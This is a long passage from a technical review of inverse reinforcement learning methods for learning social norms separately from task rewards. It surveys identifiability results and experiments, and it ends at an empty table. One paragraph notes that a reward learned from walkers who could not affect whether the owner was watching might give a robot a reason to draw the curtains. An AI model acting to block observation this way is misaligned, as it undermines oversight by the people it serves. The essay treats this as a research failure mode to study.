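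Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for soft-optimal demonstrators. Demonstrations under the same reward in two environments determine that reward up to changes that count as potential shaping in both. If the only such change is adding a constant, the reward is determined up to that constant, and Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing".

The calculation sets two expressions for the same reward equal to each other:

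τ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = τ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

With 100 states and 5 actions, two environments give 500 equations for 200 unknowns, the value of each state in each environment. Two environments can be enough when the demonstrator's choices are noisy, because noisy choices show how much better one action is than another. With a perfect demonstrator, many tasks may be needed.

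Having more equations than unknowns isn't enough, because many of the equations may be redundant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a check that an observer can run. The observer builds a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors. Its rank, which is the number of independent equations, has to be one less than the number of unknowns, or 199 in this example. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, watching two experts was enough when one's moves went astray with probability 0.2 and the other's with probability 0.4. Nearly identical environments can pass the check and still be useless in practice, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward.

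The assumption that the reward is the same in both environments is doubtful for norms. Neighbours may be more forgiving on icy days. If the penalty for stepping onto the grass fell from 4 to 3 when the path was icy, 82% of people would take the path, the same share as if the norm were a constant penalty for being on the grass. An observer who saw only these two environments couldn't tell the two norms apart.

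Observing people with different discount factors can serve the same purpose as observing different environments. If someone gives each later step half the weight of the one before, a penalty for stepping onto the grass keeps them on the path 95% of the time, while a penalty for being on the grass does so only 73% of the time. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough if the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. But the observer would have to find people who differ in patience by a known amount and hold the same norms equally strongly. This is a much less plausible assumption than that a norm stays the same when the weather changes.

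### Things that nobody in the recordings controls

Some parts of a situation, such as the weather, change regardless of what anyone does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. This matters for norms because whether the owner is watching is often such a variable.

Suppose walkers can see whether the owner is at the window but can't influence it. A residual with a penalty of 5 whenever the owner is there, whatever the walker does, predicts the same behaviour as one without the penalty. The penalty is harmless until the learner can do something the walkers could not. For example, if a robot can draw the curtains from inside, the penalty might give it a reason to do so.

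Where nobody gains such control, a partly identified reward may be enough. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned in some environments gives the best policy in a new one if watching an expert there would not have narrowed the reward further. In their test, a random wind pushed an agent around a grid with 400 states. The reward recovered from experts under four wind patterns was still wrong, but it produced the right behaviour under a new pattern.

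Knowing which features the reward depends on also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments were not enough to determine the reward, but Rolland and colleagues recovered it exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment. An observer of the garden could similarly assume that only grass and flower beds matter, but the result would depend on that list being complete.

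### Choosing which environments to watch

When demonstrations are hard to collect, the observer's choice of environments matters. Amin and Singh showed that choosing greedily from a fixed set of environments reveals as much as the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for noisy experts. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

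Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside the available set, some error can remain however many demonstrations are added, because none of the available environments reveal certain parts of the reward. For example, if every available garden has daisies all over its lawn, choosing carefully among them won't help.

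In tests with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as plain cycling did with 100. This version often chose mazes that the expert couldn't solve. When walls blocked every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered evenly among the squares it could reach, which showed that none of them was worth more than another. The equivalent for norms would be to watch people who have no errand, because if they still keep off the grass, the task can't be the reason.

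Another experiment shows the risk of relying on a single environment. Villin and colleagues trained learners on a varied set of ten environments and tested them on 1,000 new ones. IRL from one fixed environment did worse than behavioural cloning, with a worst-case loss of 0.24 against 0.20. Actively choosing environments reduced the loss to 0.13. The supposed advantage of learned rewards, that they transfer, appeared only after the learner had seen several environments.

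All the experts in these tests were simulated, and the learner knew their temperature. Villin and colleagues suggest using robotics labs and driving simulators, where the environment is easy to change. These settings suit work on friction and road conditions better than work on norms. A driver in a simulator may not be courteous to cars with nobody in them, because the expectations that support a social norm are missing.

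### Assuming part of the answer

An observer who has only one environment can add an assumption instead of an observation, such as an anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the idea in a method called GenPQR, which needs only a known weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Here μ gives the weights and g the known average. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, and the anchor can differ from state to state. GenPQR first estimates the demonstrator's policy by ordinary classification. With the temperature set to 1, it then solves a linear equation for Q:

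Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Σ_b μ(b | s') Q(s', b)]

The reward is Q(s, a), minus the μ-weighted average of Q in that state, plus g(s).

Being able to vary the anchor is useful for norms because "do nothing", which economists often use, can itself break a norm, as when someone stands still in a doorway or ignores a person who has fallen. An observer could instead use "take the path" as the anchor at the gate and "wait one's turn" in the shop. The anchor must also be common in the recordings, which favours permitted actions over forbidden ones. In simulations with 40 possible actions, an older method that learned from the anchor action alone had a mean squared error above 4, while GenPQR, which learned from all the actions, stayed below 0.5.

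The assumption that the anchor is neutral is stronger when the data come from many people. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) combine agents with different rewards and have to assume that the same known normalisation holds for all of them. For norms, this would mean assuming that everyone agrees on which actions are neutral.

A second set of data can sometimes replace the assumption. In another GenPQR simulation, one sample recorded what agents did. A separate sample, which supplied the average g, recorded how well things turned out in each state but not which action led there. With 5,000 of these extra records, the error was about half that of GenPQR with an anchor alone. People's ratings of how a walk was going at each point might serve the same purpose for norms, if the ratings were in the same units as the reward. But ratings may measure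 approval instead of the disposition to choose. Many of the women in Bicchieri's veiling example would give veiling a low rating even though they do it every day.

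## How well do algorithms recover the residual when they are given the task reward?

The uniqueness results assume that the observer knows how often people take every action in every state. A robot arm has too many possible positions for anyone to count this, so practical algorithms use neural networks to approximate the reward and the policy from a finite set of recordings. Several groups have tested such algorithms in simulation with the task reward supplied. The agent that trains alongside the learned reward usually behaves well. It is harder to learn a reward that makes a *new* agent behave well, which matters for transferring a norm to another task.

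### Adversarial IRL

Many of these algorithms build on adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for large problems with unknown transitions. It trains an agent and a *discriminator* in turn. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the agent:

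D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π is the agent's current policy and f is the reward function that the algorithm is learning. The agent trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), so it gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's.

Suppose an untrained agent crosses the lawn 90% of the time, while people take the path 88% of the time. A well-trained discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a step onto the path came from a person, and 12% for a step onto the lawn. The agent then receives a reward of about 2.2 for taking the path and −2.0 for crossing the lawn, so it shifts towards the path. Once it takes the path 88% of the time, the discriminator can only guess whether a step came from a person or the agent, and both actions receive zero reward.

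At that point f equals log π_E, the log of the expert's action probabilities, which is the reward from setting V to zero everywhere. This reward is little more than a record of what the expert did in the training environment. In a test with 16 states and randomly drawn transitions, Fu and colleagues found that an agent trained on such a reward did only slightly better than chance when the transitions changed.

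To address this, they split f into g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g depends only on the state and h absorbs the potential shaping. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the transitions are deterministic and sufficiently connected, g recovers it up to a constant. They tested this by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. An agent retrained on g learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. They also transferred a policy from a related method that imitates the expert without recovering a reward. It had run almost as well as the expert on four legs but scored −59 on two.

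When nothing changed between training and testing, the state-only version sometimes imitated worse than the unrestricted version. On a running task with a different simulated robot, it scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840. How well an agent imitates is therefore a poor predictor of whether its reward will transfer. Restricting the reward to states also rules out penalties on actions, as in repeated IRL.

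### Putting the task reward into the discriminator

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, adapted this method to a known task reward. Their example is a household robot. Checking that it has mopped the floor is fairly easy, but it should also handle delicate objects with care, save electricity and close cupboard doors. They assume that the total reward is the known task reward r_t for task t plus an unknown "common-sense" reward, the same for every task, which is a residual reward in the sense used here. Their algorithm, MT-CSIRL, uses a discriminator for each task:

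D_t(s, a, s') = exp(f(s, a, s') + r_t(s, a, s')) / (exp(f(s, a, s') + r_t(s, a, s')) + π_t(a | s))

Each task has its own policy π_t, but all the discriminators share f. For each task in turn, the algorithm runs that task's agent, updates f ten times to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, and then updates the agent twenty times on the task reward plus f. Because r_t already accounts for the goal, f only has to account for the other differences between the expert and the agent.

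With a single task, the ideal discriminator has f = log π_E − r_t. In the garden, this is the absurd residual that penalises reaching the door. Adding an errand on which reaching the door earns nothing rules out this solution, because the same f can't cancel a reward of 10 on one errand and a reward of 0 on the other.

Sharing f across tasks still leaves some distortion. To fit task t exactly, f must equal the norm plus γE[V_t(s')] − V_t(s). The values V_t differ from task to task, so a shared f can only be a compromise between them. Giving each task its own shaping term, like the h of Fu and colleagues, might remove the conflict, but Glazer and colleagues do not try it.

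They did find that training directly on r_t + f hurt task performance. They suspect that f, which starts out random, adds too much noise early on, so they train the agent on r_t + αf, with α = r_t/R_max, where R_max is the highest task reward available in one step. If R_max is 10, a step with a task reward of 2 and f = −4 receives 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 instead of −2. The learned reward gains influence as the agent gets better at the task. This *curriculum* applies only while the algorithm is learning f. The discriminator always uses the full f, as does any new agent that trains on the finished reward.

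### A well-behaved agent with a useless reward

Glazer and colleagues tested MT-CSIRL on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Meta-World has only task rewards, so they added two hidden rewards. One penalised the arm's gripper for moving faster or slower than a target speed of 0.8. The other penalised actions when the absolute values of the motor commands added up to more or less than 3. The "experts" were agents trained on the task reward plus one of these hidden rewards.

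In the simplest experiment, the algorithm saw 60,000 trajectories from one expert doing one task. The agent that trained alongside the reward learned the right speed or action size. Glazer and colleagues then trained a new agent from scratch on the task reward plus the final f, in the same task with the same target position. It completed the task every time but did not adopt the expert's speed or action size. Two other tasks gave similar results. In the speed experiment, the correlation between the learned reward and the hidden one was 0.18.

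Potential shaping could explain the low correlation, since a heavily shaped reward can look nothing like the original. But shaping doesn't change behaviour in the environment where the reward was learned, so it can't explain why retraining failed. The alternating training is the more likely cause of that failure. By the end, the agent moves much like the expert, so the discriminator is trained on few clumsy movements and may no longer score them sensibly. A new agent starts out clumsy and needs guidance on those movements. Glazer and colleagues note that alternating updates don't guarantee that the final reward can train an agent from scratch.

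### From several targets to several tasks

The next experiment varied the target within a task, for example by moving the drawer. For each of five tasks, the algorithm received 10,000 trajectories from each of five experts with different targets. New agents trained on the resulting reward reached 82–93% of the desired speed and 90–92% of the desired action size on unseen targets of the same task. The improvement came from the variety of targets, since the single-target experiment had used more trajectories in total (60,000 against 50,000).

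These rewards failed on other tasks, where new agents reached only 20–50% of the desired speed and 43–63% of the desired action size. In a later experiment, an agent with no learned reward reached about 40% and 52%, so the transferred reward probably had almost no effect. The failure is surprising because neither hidden reward depends on the task, and the one for action size doesn't even depend on the state.

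In the last experiment, the algorithm learned one reward from six tasks with five targets each, and new agents used it on a task outside the training set.

| Agent on the unseen task | Speed | Success | Action size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained on the task reward and the hidden reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Trained on the task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
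| Trained on the task reward and the learned reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Multi-task adversarial IRL without a known task reward | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed between the task-only agent and the expert, and about 86% of the gap in action size. Its correlation with the hidden reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. This is good evidence that a learned residual can work in a new task when the training tasks vary enough. However, each combination of task and target had 10,000 trajectories, so the last experiment also used six times as much data as the one with five targets. Part of the improvement may be due to the extra data.

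The agent in the bottom row had the harder task of learning the whole reward for each task. It did badly even though it had demonstrations of the test task and the agent trained on the learned common-sense reward had none. This result supports supplying the task reward whenever someone can write it down. But the comparison doesn't show how accurate the supplied reward has to be, because the algorithm received exactly the task reward that the experts had trained on.

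### How much like norms the hidden rewards were

A target speed applies at every step of every task, whereas most norms apply only in particular situations. A learner shown six parking manoeuvres in empty car parks, for example, would learn nothing about the norm against boxing in other drivers. Glazer and colleagues chose simple hidden rewards to show that IRL struggles even with these, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

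The hidden rewards also didn't compete with the task. Agents completed it every time whether or not they kept to the speed, so the experiments didn't test how far an agent would sacrifice the goal for the norm. Correlation doesn't measure this trade-off because it ignores scale. If a learner halved every penalty, the correlation would still be perfect, but a norm worth 4 in the garden would be worth only 2, just enough to offset the advantage of the lawn.

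The recordings also could not show whether the speed was a norm or a habit, so the experiments measure how well the algorithms recover the whole residual reward, not just its normative part.

### Demonstrations that leave out the goal

Subtraction is unnecessary if the demonstrators ignore the goal. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021) uses such demonstrations in a simulated burning warehouse. A robot earns a known reward for spending time on a goal tile, which could represent calling the fire brigade. Lost workers wander about, and the robot saves them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps. In the ten human demonstrations, the robot mainly headed for the workers and neglected the tile.

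Adversarial IRL learned f from these demonstrations while the agent trained on a weighted sum:

λ(f(s, a) − log π(a | s)) + (1 − λ) r_task(s, a)

With λ = 0.1, the agent both rescued workers and spent time on the tile. It had learned the first behaviour from people and the second from the known reward. But the demonstrators had left out the goal, so the norm was already separate from the task before learning began. The result shows that an agent can combine a norm with a task, but not that an algorithm can tell them apart in ordinary behaviour.

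Leaving out the goal also has drawbacks. Adversarial IRL rewards whatever the demonstrators do, and these demonstrators stayed off the tile, so the learned "norm" may include a penalty for pursuing the goal. A small λ would make that penalty less noticeable. The demonstrations also don't show how much time on the tile people would give up to save a worker, so someone has to choose λ. In the garden, people with no errand might show that they avoid the grass but not how long a detour they would accept.

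In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) set the weight using a simulated judge's answers instead of picking it by hand. They first learned a rescue reward from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained only to save people. They trained another agent on a mixture of that reward and the known task reward, and adjusted the weights after asking the judge which of two trajectories was better. The judge preferred the trajectory that saved more people and used time at the goal only to break ties. After 10 questions the agent consistently saved everyone but did somewhat worse on the goal, and after 25 it closely matched the judge's priorities.

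This is a stronger test than the warehouse experiment because a new agent learned from a finished reward, as in the retraining experiments on Meta-World. The test succeeded even though it included only one kind of task. The people and the agent started each episode in random places, which may have provided the kind of variety that moving the drawer did for the robot arm. But Peschl and colleagues did not test the rescue reward in a different environment, and their demonstrations again showed only the norm.

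### Learning penalties for a list of features

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use demonstrations that mix the goal and the norm. (They are a different group from Glazer and colleagues.) Their method, MESC-IRL, is given the environment's transitions and the task reward. It assumes that the total reward is the task reward minus a penalty, which is a weighted sum of listed features.

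The features in their tests described a 9-by-9 grid, with 81 for the squares, 8 for the directions of movement and 3 for the colour of a square, including "no colour". The algorithm repeatedly compares how often its current model and the demonstrators encounter each feature, until the frequencies match. If the model enters blue squares three times per trip on average and the demonstrators do so half as often, the algorithm raises the penalty for blue.

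An ordinary move had a reward of −4, reaching the goal +10 and breaking a constraint −50. Glazier and colleagues converted each penalty into a probability that the feature was forbidden, and counted an error when the estimate exceeded the true probability by more than a threshold. By this measure, MESC-IRL almost never found a penalty where there was none when it was given 100 demonstrations. The measure does not show whether the penalties were the right size.

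The penalty's size would have been hard to learn in these grids anyway. If a demonstrator can avoid a forbidden square with two extra moves, the detour reduces the reward by 8 and the violation reduces it by 50. At a temperature of 1, the odds of a violation are about e^(−42), which is practically zero, and they would also be practically zero if the penalty were 500. One in ten moves failed and went in a random direction, so the distance that demonstrators kept from forbidden squares gave only a little evidence of the penalty's size. The penalties that Glazier and colleagues learn are on the scale of the task reward only if the demonstrators' temperature is the one that the model assumes, although they describe this scaling as automatic.

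They chose not to count missed constraints as errors. If no sensible route goes near a forbidden square, the demonstrations contain no evidence about it, and missing it doesn't affect behaviour in that grid. But if a new goal lies beyond the square, an agent that missed the constraint may cross it.

Glazier and colleagues also tested transfer to 50 random grids with new starts, goals, colours and forbidden squares. A learner that started with penalties from an earlier grid learned faster and earned more reward than one that started from scratch. But both learners had 50 demonstrations in the new grid, so the test shows only that old penalties are a useful starting point. The test of MT-CSIRL was harder because its new agents had no demonstrations of the test task.

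A companion paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), questions whether people simply add up the goal and the penalties. It combines MESC-IRL with a psychological model in which a person attends to one consideration at a time and switches between them at random while preferences build up. This lets an agent reproduce some inconsistencies in human choices that a fixed sum of rewards can't.

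Methods for learning strict prohibitions need stronger assumptions. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) assumes that no demonstration breaks a constraint, so one person crossing the lawn would show that crossing is allowed. It also assumes, as subtraction must, that the known reward includes no penalty for breaking the unknown constraints. If the observer scores the lawn at 9 instead of 10 because people dislike crossing it, a norm worth 4 comes out as 3. The missing point stays in the old task reward and does not carry over to the next errand.

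### Successors since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a replication of MT-CSIRL as of December 2026, and the closest newer methods solve somewhat different problems. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also adds a learned term to a given reward, but learns the term from human preferences rather than demonstrations. The given reward can be a simple success signal or a formula written by a language model, and the learned term has to correct the reward's mistakes as well as add what it lacks. The learned term always lies between −1 and 1, so the method first scales down any given reward too large for the term to correct. A norm much stronger than the task reward would need a wider range.

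*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) looks for features shared by several versions of a task and learns a single reward from them. New agents successfully learned an unseen version of the task from that reward, without new demonstrations. This meets the standard that Glazer and colleagues' single-task reward failed, but the reward learned here is the total reward, which still includes the task goal.

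*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shares a discriminator across tasks, as MT-CSIRL does, to learn a new task from only a few demonstrations. It also rewards the agent for moving back towards situations the expert would be in. Across navigation and manipulation tasks, its agents succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method for each task. This figure is for agents that trained alongside the reward. The method has no known task reward to set aside, so any techniques or norms that the related tasks share go into the same signal.

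## Can the two parts be separated when the task reward is only partly known?

Subtraction needs a complete task reward, and observers often have less than that. They may know that people in the garden want to reach the door without knowing how much a saved minute is worth to them. The recordings still say something about the total reward, but any amount can move from one part to the other:

r = (r_task + h) + (r_norm − h)

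Here h can be any function of the state and action. Since 88% of people take the path, its total reward must be 2 higher than the lawn's at a temperature of 1. The task reward could favour the lawn by 2, with the norm worth 4, or it could be equal for both routes, with the norm worth 2. It could also favour the path by 2, with no norm. Watching people in more gardens doesn't help by itself, because it determines only the total reward, not how much of it comes from the task or the norm.

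Every method therefore needs a rule for dividing the total. Few methods exist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the joint problem relatively unexplored and warns that it compounds two ambiguities, one in the reward and one in the constraint. ("Constraint" is this literature's usual word for the part that limits how people pursue the task.)

Even a nearly correct task reward can lead to wrong conclusions about constraints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) infers constraints from the slope of the task reward. If people could earn more reward by moving slightly to the left but don't, a constraint presumably forbids it. A learned task reward can be accurate to within a few per cent everywhere and still slope the wrong way at that point. When the learned reward had to match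 the true slopes as well as the true values, constraint violations fell in all five test environments, from 133.5 to 51.1 in one. An observer who only partly knows the task reward can't apply this fix, because they don't have the true slopes.

### Choosing what the task may depend on

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, ask the observer only for a list of features that the task reward may use. Their algorithm, transferable constraint learning (TCL), then does three things, which it interleaves during training:

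1. It infers a total reward r from the demonstrations by IRL, along with the policy π that goes with it.
2. Among the rewards that use only the listed features, it looks for the r_task whose own policy, π_task, is closest to π.
3. It subtracts r_task from r and treats the remainder as the constraint.

"Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that π visits:

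D(π_task ‖ π) = Σ_a π_task(a | s) log(π_task(a | s)/π(a | s))

This is zero when the two policies agree. The rule credits the task with as much of the behaviour as its features can explain.

Jang and colleagues tested TCL in three simulated jobs, with 32 demonstrations of each from an agent trained to respect a hidden constraint.

| Job | Hidden constraint | Features allowed in the task reward | Test environments |
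|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying an object on a tray | Object tilts no more than 15° | Positions of the tray and the goal | 6,000, with three kinds of object |
| Following a wall | Distance from the wall stays between 0.1 and 0.15 | Distance to the goal | 100 random walls |
| Wiping a surface | Contact force stays at 0.8 or more | Distance to the goal | 100 random surfaces |

TCL broke the constraint less often than five other methods in all three jobs. With the tray, it reached the goal without a violation in up to 89.1% of trials, and its lead over the next best method reached 72% when the objects were unfamiliar. Jang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with a bar on its tray, then had it carry a T-shaped object. They describe successful runs but give no success rate.

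Surprisingly, four of the five competitors did worse than TCL even though the user supplied their task reward. Jang and colleagues found that the constraints these methods learned were strongly correlated with the task reward, whereas for TCL the correlation was close to zero. The likely reason is potential shaping. The total reward may include extra encouragement to approach the goal, and subtracting a fixed task reward leaves that encouragement in the residual, like the penalty for reaching the door in the garden example. TCL can move this encouragement into the task reward because it depends only on the distance to the goal.

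The tests suited the rule, however, because tilt, distance from the wall and contact force were not on the lists of task features. Whoever wrote the lists had already done much of the work of separating norms from task goals.

### Norms that the task absorbs

In the garden, suppose the observer knows that the task reward depends on walking time, but not how much a minute is worth. Crossing the lawn saves two minutes, and the true value of each is 1. A walker who cared only about time would then take the path 12% of the time, far from the observed 88% (a divergence of about 1.5). A walker who didn't care about time would take it 50% of the time, which is closer (about 0.4). If the observer assumes that nobody prefers to arrive later, TCL's rule therefore sets the value of time to zero. The norm is then estimated at 2 instead of 4, because the estimate leaves out the two minutes that people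 give up to follow the norm.

A norm that favours the same action as the task can go undetected. In another garden, the path is two minutes quicker than the lawn, and a norm worth 1 also favours it. If each minute saved is worth 1, the path's total advantage is 3, and 95% of people take it. A task reward of 1.5 per minute fits these choices exactly without any norm. If the lawn is half a minute quicker on the next errand, most people still take the path, but a robot that has learned only the task reward crosses the lawn.

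Using fewer task features reduces the risk that the task reward absorbs a norm. Jang and colleagues suggest that an observer without good task features can use a simple indicator of whether the goal has been reached. This task reward can't absorb a norm about the route, but it also leaves out any preference for quick routes, so that preference ends up in the constraint even though it belongs to the task.

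TCL is also sensitive to lapses by the demonstrators. When it transfers the constraint to a new task, it limits the cost of each step to the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, so if even one walker crosses the lawn, crossing falls within the limit.

The comparison of two gravel paths, where the norm doesn't apply, works here too and makes TCL's rule unnecessary. If 73% of people prefer the path that is one minute shorter, a minute changes the log-odds by 1. At the lawn, the log-odds favour the path by 2 even though it takes two minutes longer, so the norm must be worth four minutes of walking, whatever a minute is worth.

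### Treating what people share as the task

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, divide the total by comparing people who do the same task in different ways. Tennis players all want to win, but some rush to the net and others wait for mistakes. For strategy i, the model is

r_i(s, a) = r_shared(s, a) + α_i q_i(s, a)

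where r_shared is the task reward, q_i is the reward for that strategy and α_i is a weight set in advance. The method trains a discriminator and an agent for each strategy, as in adversarial IRL, and penalises large values of q_i. Anything common to all the strategies is cheaper to represent once, in r_shared. The penalty reflects an assumption that experts put completing the task ahead of doing it in their own style.

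In simulation, the shared reward was a good estimate of the true task reward. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, with 20 strategies that mostly held it at different angles, the correlation between the two was 0.998, compared with 0.51 for ordinary adversarial IRL on the pooled demonstrations. For a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89, respectively. The strategy rewards were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.78 on the pendulum.

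Chen and colleagues then had ten students guide a robot arm by hand to return table-tennis balls with a push, a slice or a topspin stroke. They kept only recordings in which the ball went back over the net and the stroke looked right. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 on the original recordings and 1.284 on copies edited so that the return failed.

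The edited copies show that the task reward responds to a successful return, but it may also contain other things. If all ten students had avoided hitting the ball at anyone standing nearby, the method would have included this in the task reward too. The students were also instructed to use particular strategies. Each student demonstrated all three strokes, and the algorithm received labels identifying them, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method finds people's own preferences.

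Norms that only some people hold can distort both parts. Suppose crossing the lawn is worth 2 more than taking the path for everyone's task, and half the walkers also hold a norm against walking on grass, worth 4. Their totals favour the path by 2, while the others' totals favour the lawn by 2. If the method averages the two groups' totals, the shared reward is equal for both routes. The people with the norm then seem to like the path, and the people without it seem to like walking on grass, although they cross the lawn only because they are in a hurry.

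### Is it the task or the norm that people share?

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes nearly the reverse of what Chen and colleagues assume. Drivers differ in what they want, such as a short trip or pleasant scenery, but all obey the same speed limits. The paper's algorithm, MOCI, sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups, learns a reward for each group, and looks for places that are off limits to everyone.

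To find these places, MOCI provisionally forbids a state that nobody visited and calculates how much more probable the recorded trips become. If the model predicted that a quarter of trips would pass through a tile, and none of 20 did, forbidding it makes the recordings about 315 times more probable. If the model predicted only 1%, they still become about 1.2 times more probable. Forbidding an unvisited place never makes the recordings less probable, so only a threshold stops the algorithm from forbidding everywhere that people had no reason to go.

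Shah and colleagues ran this on a 6-by-6 grid with ten trips by an agent that preferred grass and ten by one that preferred rocks. MOCI marked the water, which was off limits, but also several ordinary tiles that neither agent had visited. It would miss the norm in the original garden because some people cross the lawn, and MOCI marks only places that nobody enters.

Neither assumption fits the garden, where people share both the errand and the norm. Watching several people on several errands would help, because it would show what changes with the goal and what varies from person to person. What remains is common to everyone on every errand, which includes keeping off the grass but also preferences such as a dislike of long walks. Comparison alone can't separate the norm from these preferences, since everyone shares both.

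### Asking people what the parts mean

Labels offer another way to divide the reward. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories and say how much better one serves that value than the other. The method fits a separate reward to each set of comparisons. It then observes an agent's behaviour and uses IRL to find only the weights:

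r(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + …

The comparisons also cover poor options, which demonstrations provide little information about. If someone always chooses the best of three actions, their choices don't show how the other two rank.

One test used simulated firefighters with two values that are close to a norm and a goal: "professionalism" (following good practice) and "proximity" (saving as many people as possible, whatever the risk). Using rewards learned from 10,000 comparisons, the method recovered the weights six agents gave these values to within 0.002. The data were favourable, since the comparisons came from the true rewards and the IRL step used the agents' exact policies. Human experts would provide fewer comparisons and make mistakes.

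The other test used a map of Shanghai roads, with values for saving fuel, comfort and saving time. One simulated driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so fuel didn't affect its choices. The method learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Its predicted routes still matched the driver's exactly, because roads on this map that save time also tend to save fuel. If saving time is the task and saving fuel is the norm, the method attributed a norm to the driver that the driver doesn't hold. The mistake would show only where saving time conflicts with saving fuel, for example on a new road that is fast but uses more fuel.

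Labels help only if the list of them is complete. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that anything not on the list, including personal needs, matters only as a tie-breaker. A driver who takes the same quiet road out of habit might therefore appear to care about comfort.

People must also agree on what the labels mean. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups of people who weigh the values differently, and assumes a near-consensus on what each value means. Without that consensus, a difference in meaning could be mistaken for a difference in weight. For example, two groups might care equally about fairness, but one might mean an equal division of work and the other a balance between what each person gives and receives.

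A designer can instead define the parts by formula. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, combines two hand-written rewards for a car at a junction:

cos(α) r_individual + sin(α) r_social

The individual reward covers progress, speed and avoiding crashes. The social reward goes up when the car slows for others and down when it makes them brake. The designer chooses an angle α that sets the balance between the two, and the method learns a reward from a mixture of drivers while pulling it towards this combination. The designer can therefore control how considerate the car is, but the method doesn't discover which norms the drivers followed, and the social part omits any courtesy that isn't in its formula.

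### Shared building blocks without labels

Tran and colleagues' method finds common components without anyone naming them. It assumes that each person's log-odds between actions are a weighted mix of a few shared patterns, called bases. Given a known normalisation, such as an anchor action, each of these patterns can be converted into a reward, and a person's reward is approximately a mix of those rewards with the same weights.

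This lets the learner estimate the rewards of someone who has never been to the garden, by inferring their weights from their behaviour elsewhere and the bases there from other people's behaviour in the garden. With 128 simulated agents, the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that an agent had not visited was 0.88 for highway driving, 0.53 for navigating rooms and 0.78 for a recommendation system. Learning from each agent separately gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18.

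We can identify a place's norms only if its visitors vary enough in what they care about. If only people who care about lawns ever visit the garden, their behaviour doesn't show what anyone else would do there.

The bases also don't correspond to a task and a norm. Suppose one base, S, rewards speed, another, G, rewards keeping off the grass, and someone's reward is 3S + G. The bases S + G and S − G fit equally well, because 2(S + G) + (S − G) is the same reward. Either pair gives each person the same total reward, so the method can predict their behaviour, but someone still has to specify which combination is the norm, which they could do with labelled comparisons.

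### Where each rule puts a norm on the wrong side

Another rule treats whatever stays the same across tasks as the norm. MT-CSIRL used this rule together with known task rewards. Without those rewards, the norm would also include anything else all the tasks share, such as the effort of moving. Each rule can also mistake a real norm for part of the task goal.

| Rule | Counts as the task | Counts as the norm | A norm on the wrong side |
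|---|---|---|---|
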